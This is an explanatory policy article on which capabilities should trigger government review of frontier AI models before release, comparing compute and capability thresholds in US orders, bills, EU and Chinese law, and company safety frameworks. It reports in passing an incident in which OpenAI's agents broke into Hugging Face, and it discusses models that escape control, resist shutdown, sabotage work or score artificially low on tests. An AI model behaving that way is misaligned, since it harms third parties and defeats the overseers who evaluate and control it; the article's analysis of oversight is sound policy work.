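# Disagreement between regulators and AI developers over which capabilities should trigger pre-deployment review

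## What pre-deployment review is and what can trigger it

In a pre-deployment review, a public authority or an outside evaluator examines an AI model before its developer releases it. These reviews concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. They exist because the skills that make such a model useful to a programmer or a biologist can also help someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The largest American developers already let government testers examine some of their models before release. But developers and governments have not settled the trigger, the condition that makes a review due.

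"Frontier model" has two meanings in this debate. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper with contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models (broadly trained models that people can adapt to many tasks) that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the think tank Center for American Progress, defines them as general-purpose models that match or exceed the best now available. A hazardous model that rivals have overtaken would still be a frontier model under the first definition but not the second. The think tank puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead, and counts Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the others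 building such models.

Four public bodies matter most in pre-deployment review. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), and the center is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most documents from 2026 use the older acronym. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's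 *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

The second American body is the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency within the Defense Department. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 makes its director responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" based on a classified cyber benchmark, while NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* assigns that center the unclassified evaluations. The British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, is part of the government's technology department and also tests models by agreement with developers. The EU AI Office, inside the European Commission,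 oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act and is the only one of the four bodies that works from a statute written for AI.

Private evaluators also do some of this work. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that six companies that signed a White House accord in September 2026 later agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of that year. The Associated Press pointed out that a developer can restrict what a private evaluator can examine, or stop using it.

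### Notification, evaluation, approval and recall

People use "review" for several different acts. Notification means that the developer tells an authority that a model exists or is coming. Evaluation means that someone outside the company tests the model. Approval means that the developer can't release the model until an authority agrees. Recall means that an authority makes the developer withdraw a model after release. An authority can have any one of these powers without the others, and a person can support one and oppose another.

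Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for evaluation without approval. Under its voluntary framework, developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", a stage that may itself precede public release. The same section disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. However, NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a mandatory regime would need exactly the kind of government benchmark for dangerous ability that the order creates.

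OpenAI's position is divided in the same way. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the company limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners vetted by the federal government, but said this kind of access process should not become the long-term default. The Center for American Progress opposes what it regards as secret approval by the White House, yet it wants Congress to consider a temporary recall power that would let the president restrict a model, subject to disclosure and the courts.

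The four acts also affect one another. If an agency has no power to block a release but has recently forced another company to withdraw a model, the next developer it asks to delay has reason to treat the request as an order. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the voluntary American program as preapproval in all but name, and so does the Center for American Progress. Both cite the events of June 2026, when the administration cut off public access to Anthropic's model Fable and OpenAI then restricted GPT-5.6. That sequence fits their reading, but it doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if Fable had stayed available.

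A bill can also combine these acts on purpose. The American AI Security Act, introduced in the House in November 2026, would generally require developers to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but would let them deploy anyway if the government missed its deadline. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* gives that deadline as 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension.

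### The kinds of trigger

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the trigger a developer can check earliest. For a standard language model, the main training run takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of adjustable parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A company planning a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens can therefore calculate before training that the run will need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Later rounds of training add to the total and are harder to plan, but the estimate is good enough to give an authority advance notice.

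Compute is a weak trigger because it measures the resources used to train a model rather than the model's abilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described two resulting problems in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Better algorithms can put harmful abilities into smaller models that fall below the threshold, and evaluators may be overwhelmed by large models that do nothing alarming. The Forum advised using compute at most as a first filter. Anderljung and colleagues had also proposed a compute threshold for initially identifying candidate models, while warning that good data and new algorithms can produce leading performance too.

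Developer size, measured by annual revenue for example, can also be known before training ends because it doesn't depend on the model. People propose this trigger mainly to spare small firms the paperwork. But it misses small firms with dangerous models, and revenue may lag well behind capability because a laboratory can spend investors' money on training long before it earns anything.

A trigger based on measured capability depends directly on the abilities people worry about, such as whether a model can find and exploit software flaws without help. The Frontier Model Forum calls this the most common kind of threshold in developers' own safety frameworks and presents it as a compromise. In principle, it would be better to limit risk itself, as aviation regulators do when they cap the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. But frontier AI lacks aviation's decades of accident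 data and well-understood ways of failing, so developers measure capability and infer the risk. These measurements don't account for who will use the model, with which tools, or against what defenses.

Capability triggers also have a timing problem, because nobody can measure a model's final abilities until it is finished. Testers can examine partly trained versions, but Anderljung and colleagues argued that dangerous abilities can appear unpredictably and go undetected, which is why their definition covers models that *could* have them. And if a test score triggers the review, someone must first run a smaller evaluation to find out whether the full one is due. It matters a great deal whether the developer or the government runs the first one.

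Evaluators can measure capability with safeguards on or off. Safeguards are the filters, refusals and access limits that restrict what users can get from a model. NIST reports that developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, and the Frontier Model Forum likewise defines capability thresholds by the risk a model would pose "absent mitigation measures". The argument for testing this way is that users find ways around safeguards, and someone who obtains the model's files can remove them. Testers can also start before the developer has finished building the safeguards. However, this method doesn't test the product customers will get. A developer that offers a model only through a closely monitored service can fairly object that it never meant to release the version tested.

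Designation differs because it depends on an official's judgment. Under Executive Order 14409, the main example, a developer can ask whether a model still under development qualifies, but it cannot work out the answer alone because the benchmark is classified. Breaking Defense (2026) noted that developers may never learn the result of the assessment, and quoted Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, who objected that being labeled isn't voluntary even if cooperating is. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that, as of mid-October 2026, the administration had not published the framework and outsiders did not know which models it covered. Designation can adapt quickly to a surprise, but it misses whatever the official isn't looking for. This order covers only cyber abilities, so a model that helped with pathogens but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it.

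The last kind of trigger, substantial modification, applies only after a model is released. Developers keep training released models and attach new tools to them, and Anderljung and colleagues recommended repeating the risk assessment when significant new information about capabilities emerges. The American AI Security Act would require a new review before a substantially modified model is deployed. This trigger provides no information before the original training ends. It also depends on what counts as "substantial", and a rule for developers would not cover changes that users make themselves, such as by retraining a model whose files are public.

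### Two errors and one line

Any trigger can go wrong in two ways. It can send a harmless model to review, which takes up the developer's time and the reviewers' attention, or it can let a dangerous model through unreviewed. Lowering the score at which a given test triggers review means that fewer dangerous models go unreviewed, but more harmless ones are sent to review. Raising the score has the opposite effect.

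A little arithmetic shows why two sensible people can want different lines. Let *p* be the probability, before any test, that a new model is dangerous. Let *M* be the cost of missing a dangerous model and *R* the cost of reviewing a harmless one. Let *L* be the likelihood ratio of a test score: how many times more probable that score is if the model is dangerous than if it is harmless. To keep the expected cost of errors as low as possible, one should review whenever

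*L* > (1 − *p*) × *R* / (*p* × *M*).

A hypothetical example shows how a regulator and a developer can agree on what a test score indicates and still disagree about whether a review is due. Here *L* is how many times likelier the score is to come from a dangerous model than from a harmless one. A regulator who thinks one model in ten is dangerous, and that missing one is 100 times as bad as a needless review, should review whenever *L* exceeds 0.09. That includes models whose scores are up to eleven times likelier to come from a harmless model. A developer who thinks one model in a hundred is dangerous, and that a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless review, should wait until *L* is about 5.

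Only a better test reduces both false alarms and missed dangerous models at once. Running two tests in sequence is a partial remedy, and this is what people mean when they call compute a first filter. The second test can clear models that the first flagged wrongly, but it cannot catch a dangerous model that the first missed. If the compute filter catches 90 percent of dangerous models and the capability test catches 80 percent of those that reach it, together they catch 72 percent of dangerous models.

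An office with $10 million a year that spends its time on harmless models will also do a worse job of reviewing a dangerous one. Some dangerous models may be missed for reasons unrelated to where the threshold is set. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the voluntary American scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, or if the review was too short to find the risks.

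### What the parties can disagree about

Disputes over triggers mix four questions: what the model can do, whether the test shows it, whether a review is worthwhile, and who gets to decide. Separating them is useful because they are resolved in different ways. Evidence can narrow disagreement about the first two, but it helps much less when people weigh the outcomes differently, and hardly at all when they reject each other's authority to decide.

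A reviewer and a developer may disagree about what a model can do. For example, the reviewer may believe that the model can give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen, which is the Frontier Model Forum's example of an unacceptable ability, while the developer believes that it can't. Each may have evidence the other lacks, since the developer knows how it trained the model and a government may keep its own results classified.

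Two people can accept the same score and draw different conclusions from it if they disagree about whether the test is valid. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, gave the Associated Press the example of an AI agent booking a flight. Older methods check only whether the booking went through, so an agent that made a serious mistake along the way would pass, and nobody would know without examining every step it took.

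President Trump said he called off the first planned signing of his executive order because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, wants mandatory review of powerful models before deployment. The two men could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether review is worth a month's delay.

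*Authority to decide.* WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, noted that the order leaves designation to the director of the NSA, rather than to a civilian agency such as the Commerce Department, as one might expect, and that the process will probably run without public rulemaking. Just Security objected on the more basic ground that a president would need an existing statute or a new law from Congress to make a permit compulsory. Someone who holds that view could think a model is dangerous, trust the test, and favor a delay, but still deny that the White House may impose one.

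## Triggers written into laws, orders and bills

Executive Order 14409 deals with the review of new models in one short section. According to the Federal Register, the Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security had 60 days from June 2, 2026 to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the NSA sets the threshold for a covered frontier model and must first consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, but doesn't need their agreement.

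The framework also lets developers help choose the "trusted partners" who receive a covered model after the government. The government's 30 days of access are a maximum, so a two-day review would also comply with the order. The order attaches no consequence to the test results, so on the text alone, a developer can still give the model to its partners after the 30 days even if testers find problems.

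The order's disclaimer about mandatory licensing only stops officials from citing the section as the source of a power to require licenses. It does not affect any such power that another law may confer. Another clause states that the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer could not sue to enforce the 30-day limit if an agency kept its model for 45 days. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the order does not itself define "covered frontier model" and relies on existing appropriations, so it is unclear who will pay for the work.

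### Compute lines in Europe and the American states

Article 51 of the EU AI Act of 2024 puts a general-purpose model in a stricter class, models "with systemic risk", if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its training compute passes 10²⁵ operations. The provider (the Act's word for the developer) must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will.

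A provider can contest the presumption by submitting evidence that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it, and the Commission may accept or reject that evidence. The Commission may also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex lists what it should consider: the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results and the number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission can also change the compute threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

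Classification requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, but it doesn't start a waiting period. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to run its own evaluation and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In the terms of the previous section, the Act has notification, some evaluation and recall, but no approval.

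California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and counts later fine-tuning toward the total. The earlier example, a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, uses 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so it would be presumed risky under EU law but would not count as a frontier model under California's. A model of that size would need about 42 trillion training tokens to cross the California threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump rescinded in January 2025, also used 10²⁶ for its reporting duty, but set a much lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. SB 53 has no equivalent to that lower threshold, which was an attempt to tie compute to a particular danger.

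A developer above California's threshold must publish a report on a new model before or when releasing it, but no agency tests the model before release. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summarize their risk assessments in the report. They must report serious incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

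The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 forbade developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, drops that prohibition and largely follows California's, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, identifies independent third-party audits as the main feature that distinguishes Illinois's SB 315 from the California and New York laws. Such audits examine a company's safety practices, which is different from holding back a particular model until someone has examined it.

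### China's test before public launch

China requires an assessment before many AI services open to the public, but its trigger is whether a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, providers of such services must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the internet regulator. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organizations that develop a model without offering it to the public. In practice, companies wait for the regulator to register a service before they launch it.

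The tests mostly concern what the model writes. A 2024 technical standard required providers to compile at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from inciting subversion of the state to infringing copyright, and required the model to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse. The Measures apply to models open to the public, however capable they are, so a model that can break into power stations would fall outside them if only its developer used it. China's example shows that a government can make review before release routine, but it gives little guidance on where to set a threshold for dangerous capability, because the Measures don't set one.

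### Mandatory review by the NSA

The American AI Security Act would make the executive order's voluntary access mandatory. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, had objected to the order on the day he learned its terms. In his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), he acknowledged that responsible developers had worked with the government but argued that nobody could count on this remaining the norm. He announced the Act in September and introduced it with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, on November 10, according to MeriTalk.

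The bill leaves the threshold for review to the Commerce Department, which would write regulations for "covered foundation models" in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA. Nobody yet knows whether the threshold will depend on compute, a test score or something else. Once a model is covered, its developer would have to give the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. MeriTalk reports that reviewers would look for abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. This is broader than the executive order's threshold, which covers only cyber capabilities.

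The deadline for a review matters as much as its scope. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that the NSA could extend its 30-day review only once, by another 30 days. If the government runs late, the developer could deploy, which protects companies from an agency that delays a release by doing nothing. However, a short-staffed agency would let models through by default, and it is most likely to be short-staffed when several developers finish models at about the same time.

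If the NSA finishes its review, deployment would generally depend on its recommendations, which would give the agency something close to a power of approval. Gottheimer said he wants a government agency in this role because outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace it.

### The FRONTIER Act and the June draft

On June 4, 2026, two days after Trump signed his order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the draft's main duties applied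 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months. The draft would have given CAISI oversight and $300 million over three years.

The June draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill, so its sponsors divided it up. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, traces its safety provisions into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which was introduced on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The July bill kept much of the draft's vocabulary. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* lists "independent verification organization" and "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the draft's defined terms, and both are central to the July bill.

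The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and adds duties according to the developer's size over the previous 36 months. A "large" developer has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, those thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. Counting spending partly answers the objection that revenue lags behind capability, but a company that spent $20 billion and had no revenue would still have only the basic duties. Compute and money determine who is covered, and capability comes in later, so Saxena's description of the bill as setting obligations according to what a system can do doesn't match how coverage works.

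The basic duty, as in California, is to publish a report before or at release, including any catastrophic risk assessments the developer made under its framework and their results. Large developers must also adopt a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit and register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. They could not develop or deploy a frontier model without a current registration, but registering requires only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and no information about the model. Very large developers must give a licensed verification organization continuing access to their records and systems, and the organization must report at least every six months. None of these requirements delays a release so that an outside party can test the model.

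The bill would require a developer's framework to identify the capability thresholds the company uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, but the bill doesn't set a capability threshold of its own. Whether protection is adequate would depend on weighing a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk. Two people who agree about the risk could therefore disagree about whether the protection is adequate if one expects greater benefits from the model.

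Capability also matters to the bill's emergency power, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, internal use or deployment on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in which the model helped make a weapon, acted harmfully without meaningful human oversight or escaped control. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final order after 90, and renewal requires a fresh finding. At a hearing, the Secretary has to justify the order. A verification organization that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The emergency power would be the only way for any federal official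 to restrict a frontier model on those grounds.

The Secretary could use this power before a release. But the department would not routinely review the finished model, so it would depend on referrals from verifiers and on the quarterly summaries that large developers must send about risks from internal use.

The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. If better algorithms put dangerous abilities into models trained with 10²⁵ operations, only Congress could extend the bill to cover those models. The European Commission does not face this restriction. Allowing only increases makes sense if the main worry is that ordinary models will exceed a fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper, but it is a mistake if the main worry is that dangerous models will get smaller.

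The other detail is how the bill treats marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do with other models and tools. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information that is publicly accessible in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". Under that clause, a developer could defend itself by showing that the information is in a textbook, but not by showing that a rival's chatbot provides it. Yet the clause on weapons covers only assistance "that is not publicly available", and a lawyer could argue that a rival's chatbot makes the assistance public. Commerce and a developer could therefore have the same test results and still end up in court over which reading governs.

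*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. The July text bars states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The reworked version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, and would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had hoped for a floor vote in December. If this bill and Gottheimer's don't pass before this Congress ends in early January, they would have to be reintroduced in a House with a Democratic majority.

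Other proposals would base the trigger on capability itself. Senate bill text from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) defines a frontier model as one that performs well, or could after modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The definition sets no numerical threshold, so someone still has to decide what counts as performing well. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would forbid the release of systems with certain abilities. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), these include speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without authorization and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down.

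The table compares the main texts as they stood in December 2026. The last two rows are bills, not law.

| Text | Trigger | Who measures | Is the line public? | Length of review | When time runs out | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Cyber ability above a threshold set by the NSA director | Federal agencies, with a classified benchmark | No | Up to 30 days, voluntary | Developer may go ahead | None in the order |
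| EU AI Act | Presumption at 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Developer counts compute; Commission can evaluate | Yes for compute; designation takes judgment | No fixed review before release | No waiting period | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations, with further duties above $500 million in revenue | Developer | Yes | None | No waiting period | None; fines for violations |
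| China's Interim Measures | Public service able to influence opinion or mobilize people | Provider, then the internet regulator | Rules and content standard are public | No fixed period | No automatic permission | Yes, in practice, through registration |
| American AI Security Act | "Covered" model, as Commerce regulations define it | NSA | Not yet settled | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | Developer may deploy | Yes, until the developer carries out NSA recommendations |
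| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ operations, with tiers by revenue and spending | Developer; licensed verifier for the very largest | Yes for compute and size | None before release; continuing assessment of the very largest developers | No waiting period; emergency orders expire after 45 or 90 days | Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk |

### Should the government publish the line?

Every public trigger in the table is based on compute, money or the kind of service, and the only trigger in force that is based on dangerous capability is secret. A government could publish a capability trigger, and there are good reasons to want one.

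A developer needs to know whether to plan for a review. Suppose a company believes that the NSA's threshold, translated into points on the company's own cyber test, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 40 and 80, and its new model scores 55. The chance that the model is covered is then 15/40, or 37.5 percent. If a covered model always waits the full 30 days, the expected delay is about 11 days, but the actual delay will be either 30 days or none, and the company can't tell customers which. If the threshold were public, the company could at least run its own version of the test and make a plan.

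A public threshold also lets outsiders check that officials treat companies alike. If the test and threshold are secret and the government reviews one company's model but not a rival's, outsiders can't tell whether the scores justified the difference or the first company had displeased the White House. Independent researchers also can't check whether high scores are more common among dangerous models than among harmless ones, so a poor test could stay in use for years.

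A company that knows the threshold for review can game it by training its model on similar problems, or by stopping at 59 when review starts at 60. If the company has really made its model worse at breaking into networks, the threshold has done some good without a review. The harm comes when a model only scores badly on the test and a user can restore the ability with a better prompt or a little retraining. Testers can guard against that by putting real effort into elicitation, meaning the tools, settings and attempts they use to bring out what a model can do, and keeping the threshold secret does little to help them.

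The case for secrecy is stronger when the test itself contains sensitive information. A realistic benchmark for advanced hacking might include unfixed software flaws or methods that an intelligence agency uses, and publishing it would reveal them to attackers. A foreign government could learn even from the scores which kinds of network American officials think a model can break into. Gottheimer's point about security clearances rests on the same concern, since testers need to see the threat intelligence to build the most realistic test.

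However, the case for secrecy supports hiding the test questions more than hiding the threshold. The NSA could state that review begins when a model completes, without human help, an intrusion into a defended corporate network in more than half of its attempts, and keep the test networks classified. A description this loose wouldn't settle close cases, and a precise one would reveal some of what secrecy is meant to protect, but even the loose one would tell most developers that they are far below the threshold. They can't learn that now without asking.

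The executive order provides for sharing assessments with developers "as appropriate". If officials do share them, a laboratory that submits several models a year can estimate the secret threshold by comparing the assessments with its own test scores, while a new company submitting its first model has no earlier assessments to compare. Over time, the threshold would be secret mainly from new companies and the public, which is hard to justify on security grounds.

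The FRONTIER Act requires some openness. If the Secretary of Commerce has published methods that bear on an emergency finding, the Secretary must apply them and attach the technical assessment. But the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish any, so this duty might never apply. On balance, publishing a description of the threshold while keeping the test items secret seems better than publishing everything or nothing, at least for cyber abilities, where the sensitive information is mostly in the test items.

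### From text to practice

The wording of these texts leaves officials room for judgment, which makes their decisions hard to predict. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent risk as a "present or impending" one, which doesn't settle whether a danger six months away qualifies. Under Gottheimer's bill, the NSA might recommend a small filter or a complete retraining. Even a compute threshold, which looks more objective, relies on the developer's own count, and an authority that suspects a miscount has to find out how the company trained its model.

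Officials may also take actions that the text does not cover. The June 2 executive order has no provision for withdrawing a model from public use. By July 9, the Congressional Research Service had cited the administration's demand that Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and had suggested that Congress consider how such demands affect companies' willingness to comply.

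## Thresholds that developers set for themselves and propose for law

Under California's SB 53, large developers choose their own capability thresholds, as they would under the FRONTIER Act. They set out these thresholds in documents usually called safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve companies. METR found capability thresholds in nine of them, most often for help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and automated AI research. All twelve companies plan safeguards for released models and allow for later changes to their frameworks. Only seven frameworks cover elicitation, the attempt to bring out a model's abilities during testing, so a low score at the other five companies might reflect a weak attempt.

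### From a threat scenario to a release decision

A company starts with a threat scenario, a specific way someone could use a model to cause severe harm. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, a person with basic technical training uses a model to make a known biological weapon. The company then sets a capability threshold, the ability a model would need to make the scenario realistic. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) has two thresholds for each category of danger. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it could create a new kind of threat. In biology, a model is High if it meaningfully helps a novice, compared with the tools available in 2021.

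Evaluators then test the model. They can compare its answers to long questions about dangerous biology with those of experts, or run an uplift trial, which measures how much better novices do a task with the model than without it. If OpenAI rates the model High, it must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before releasing it. If it rates the model Critical, it needs safeguards even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards to require.

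The weak point is deciding whether a test result meets the threshold. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, found no clear mapping between OpenAI's levels and particular tests or scores. Without such a mapping, it's unclear whether a model provides "meaningful" help if it raises the share of novices who complete a laboratory task from 10 to 20 percent.

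OpenAI applied its own threshold to a model called Astra in August 2026. After internal tests and expert assessments, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability, and it acted without waiting for proof. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stricter isolation for work on Astra, monitoring whenever the model used tools, and many training and testing jobs that stayed paused until they met the new standard. The monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. The threshold led to these measures, but OpenAI was also responding to a July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and it's hard to tell how much the threshold would have changed without that incident.

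### Where the companies draw their lines

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic's system cards (its reports on new models) call them CB-1 and CB-2. A model meets CB-1 if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model meets CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists whose scarce expertise is now the main obstacle to making such weapons. The other two thresholds cover AI systems in a position to sabotage important work and systems that automate research.

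Anthropic has struggled to define the research threshold. A model meets it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example, effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, so doubled progress means 81-fold growth (9 × 9). If growth would have slowed to threefold without AI tools, and the tools keep it at ninefold, they have doubled the pace relative to what it would have been (3 × 3 = 9). The model still does not meet the threshold, because Anthropic specified in July that steady overall progress doesn't count, however much AI contributes to it.

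Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a critical capability level as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a given scenario. Because the company runs its full assessment only at intervals, it also sets lower alert thresholds, meant to warn that a model may reach the critical level before the next assessment. A model gets a closer look when it reaches an alert threshold, and at the critical level it needs safeguards and a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, added "tracked" levels for risks that are significant but less severe.

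Meta and xAI set thresholds differently in the versions of their safety policies that METR compared in December 2025. Meta asked whether a model would *uniquely* enable a catastrophic scenario, and committed to stop development if a model reached the critical level and Meta couldn't reduce the risk. xAI relied heavily on benchmark scores. An outsider can check a score more easily than a phrase like "meaningful assistance", but the score's usefulness depends on the quality of the benchmark. xAI also kept some discretion by describing thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

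The companies differ on whether a danger counts if another company's model already poses it. Suppose a rival publishes an equally capable model with no safeguards. Because Meta's threshold includes the word "uniquely", Meta's model might not reach it at all. OpenAI's biological threshold compares a model with the tools of 2021, so the rival's release doesn't change whether OpenAI's model is rated High. Google DeepMind would still treat its model as having reached the critical level, but could cite the rival's model as evidence that its own release adds little risk. Anthropic also allows this argument from marginal risk, but if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on it, the board and an independent trust must approve the risk report behind that decision.

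If every company judges its models by marginal risk, one careless release relaxes the standard for all of them. It also widens the disagreement between regulators and developers, because a regulator concerned with total risk has more reason to review the next model, while the model's developer has less reason to think a review is worthwhile.

### When a threshold brings in outsiders

When a model crosses one of these thresholds, the company usually has to protect it better but doesn't have to show it to anyone outside the company. OpenAI consults outside experts. Google DeepMind may involve governments and other outsiders "where appropriate", which leaves the choice to the company. Government testers examine some of these companies' models before release, but under separate voluntary agreements.

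Anthropic has the clearest trigger for outside review. Its policy requires outside review when a risk report covers a model that meets the automated-research threshold and the public version of the report omits too much for a reader to judge its conclusions. The trust can also request a review. But the chemical and biological thresholds don't trigger one, so a model that could help a small team cause a pandemic wouldn't need outside review on that ground alone.

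Even when an outside review is due, it may come after customers have started using the model. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months rather than with each model, and asks reviewers to comment on its reasoning within 30 days of receiving a report. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to deploy.

### Changing a threshold after writing it

A company can change the thresholds it sets for itself. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, included a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic made this a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing, because it had decided that those abilities, at the levels it first considered, didn't call for stronger safeguards. It also dropped a fixed safety margin between the models it tested and the threshold, saying the science couldn't support a precise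 number.

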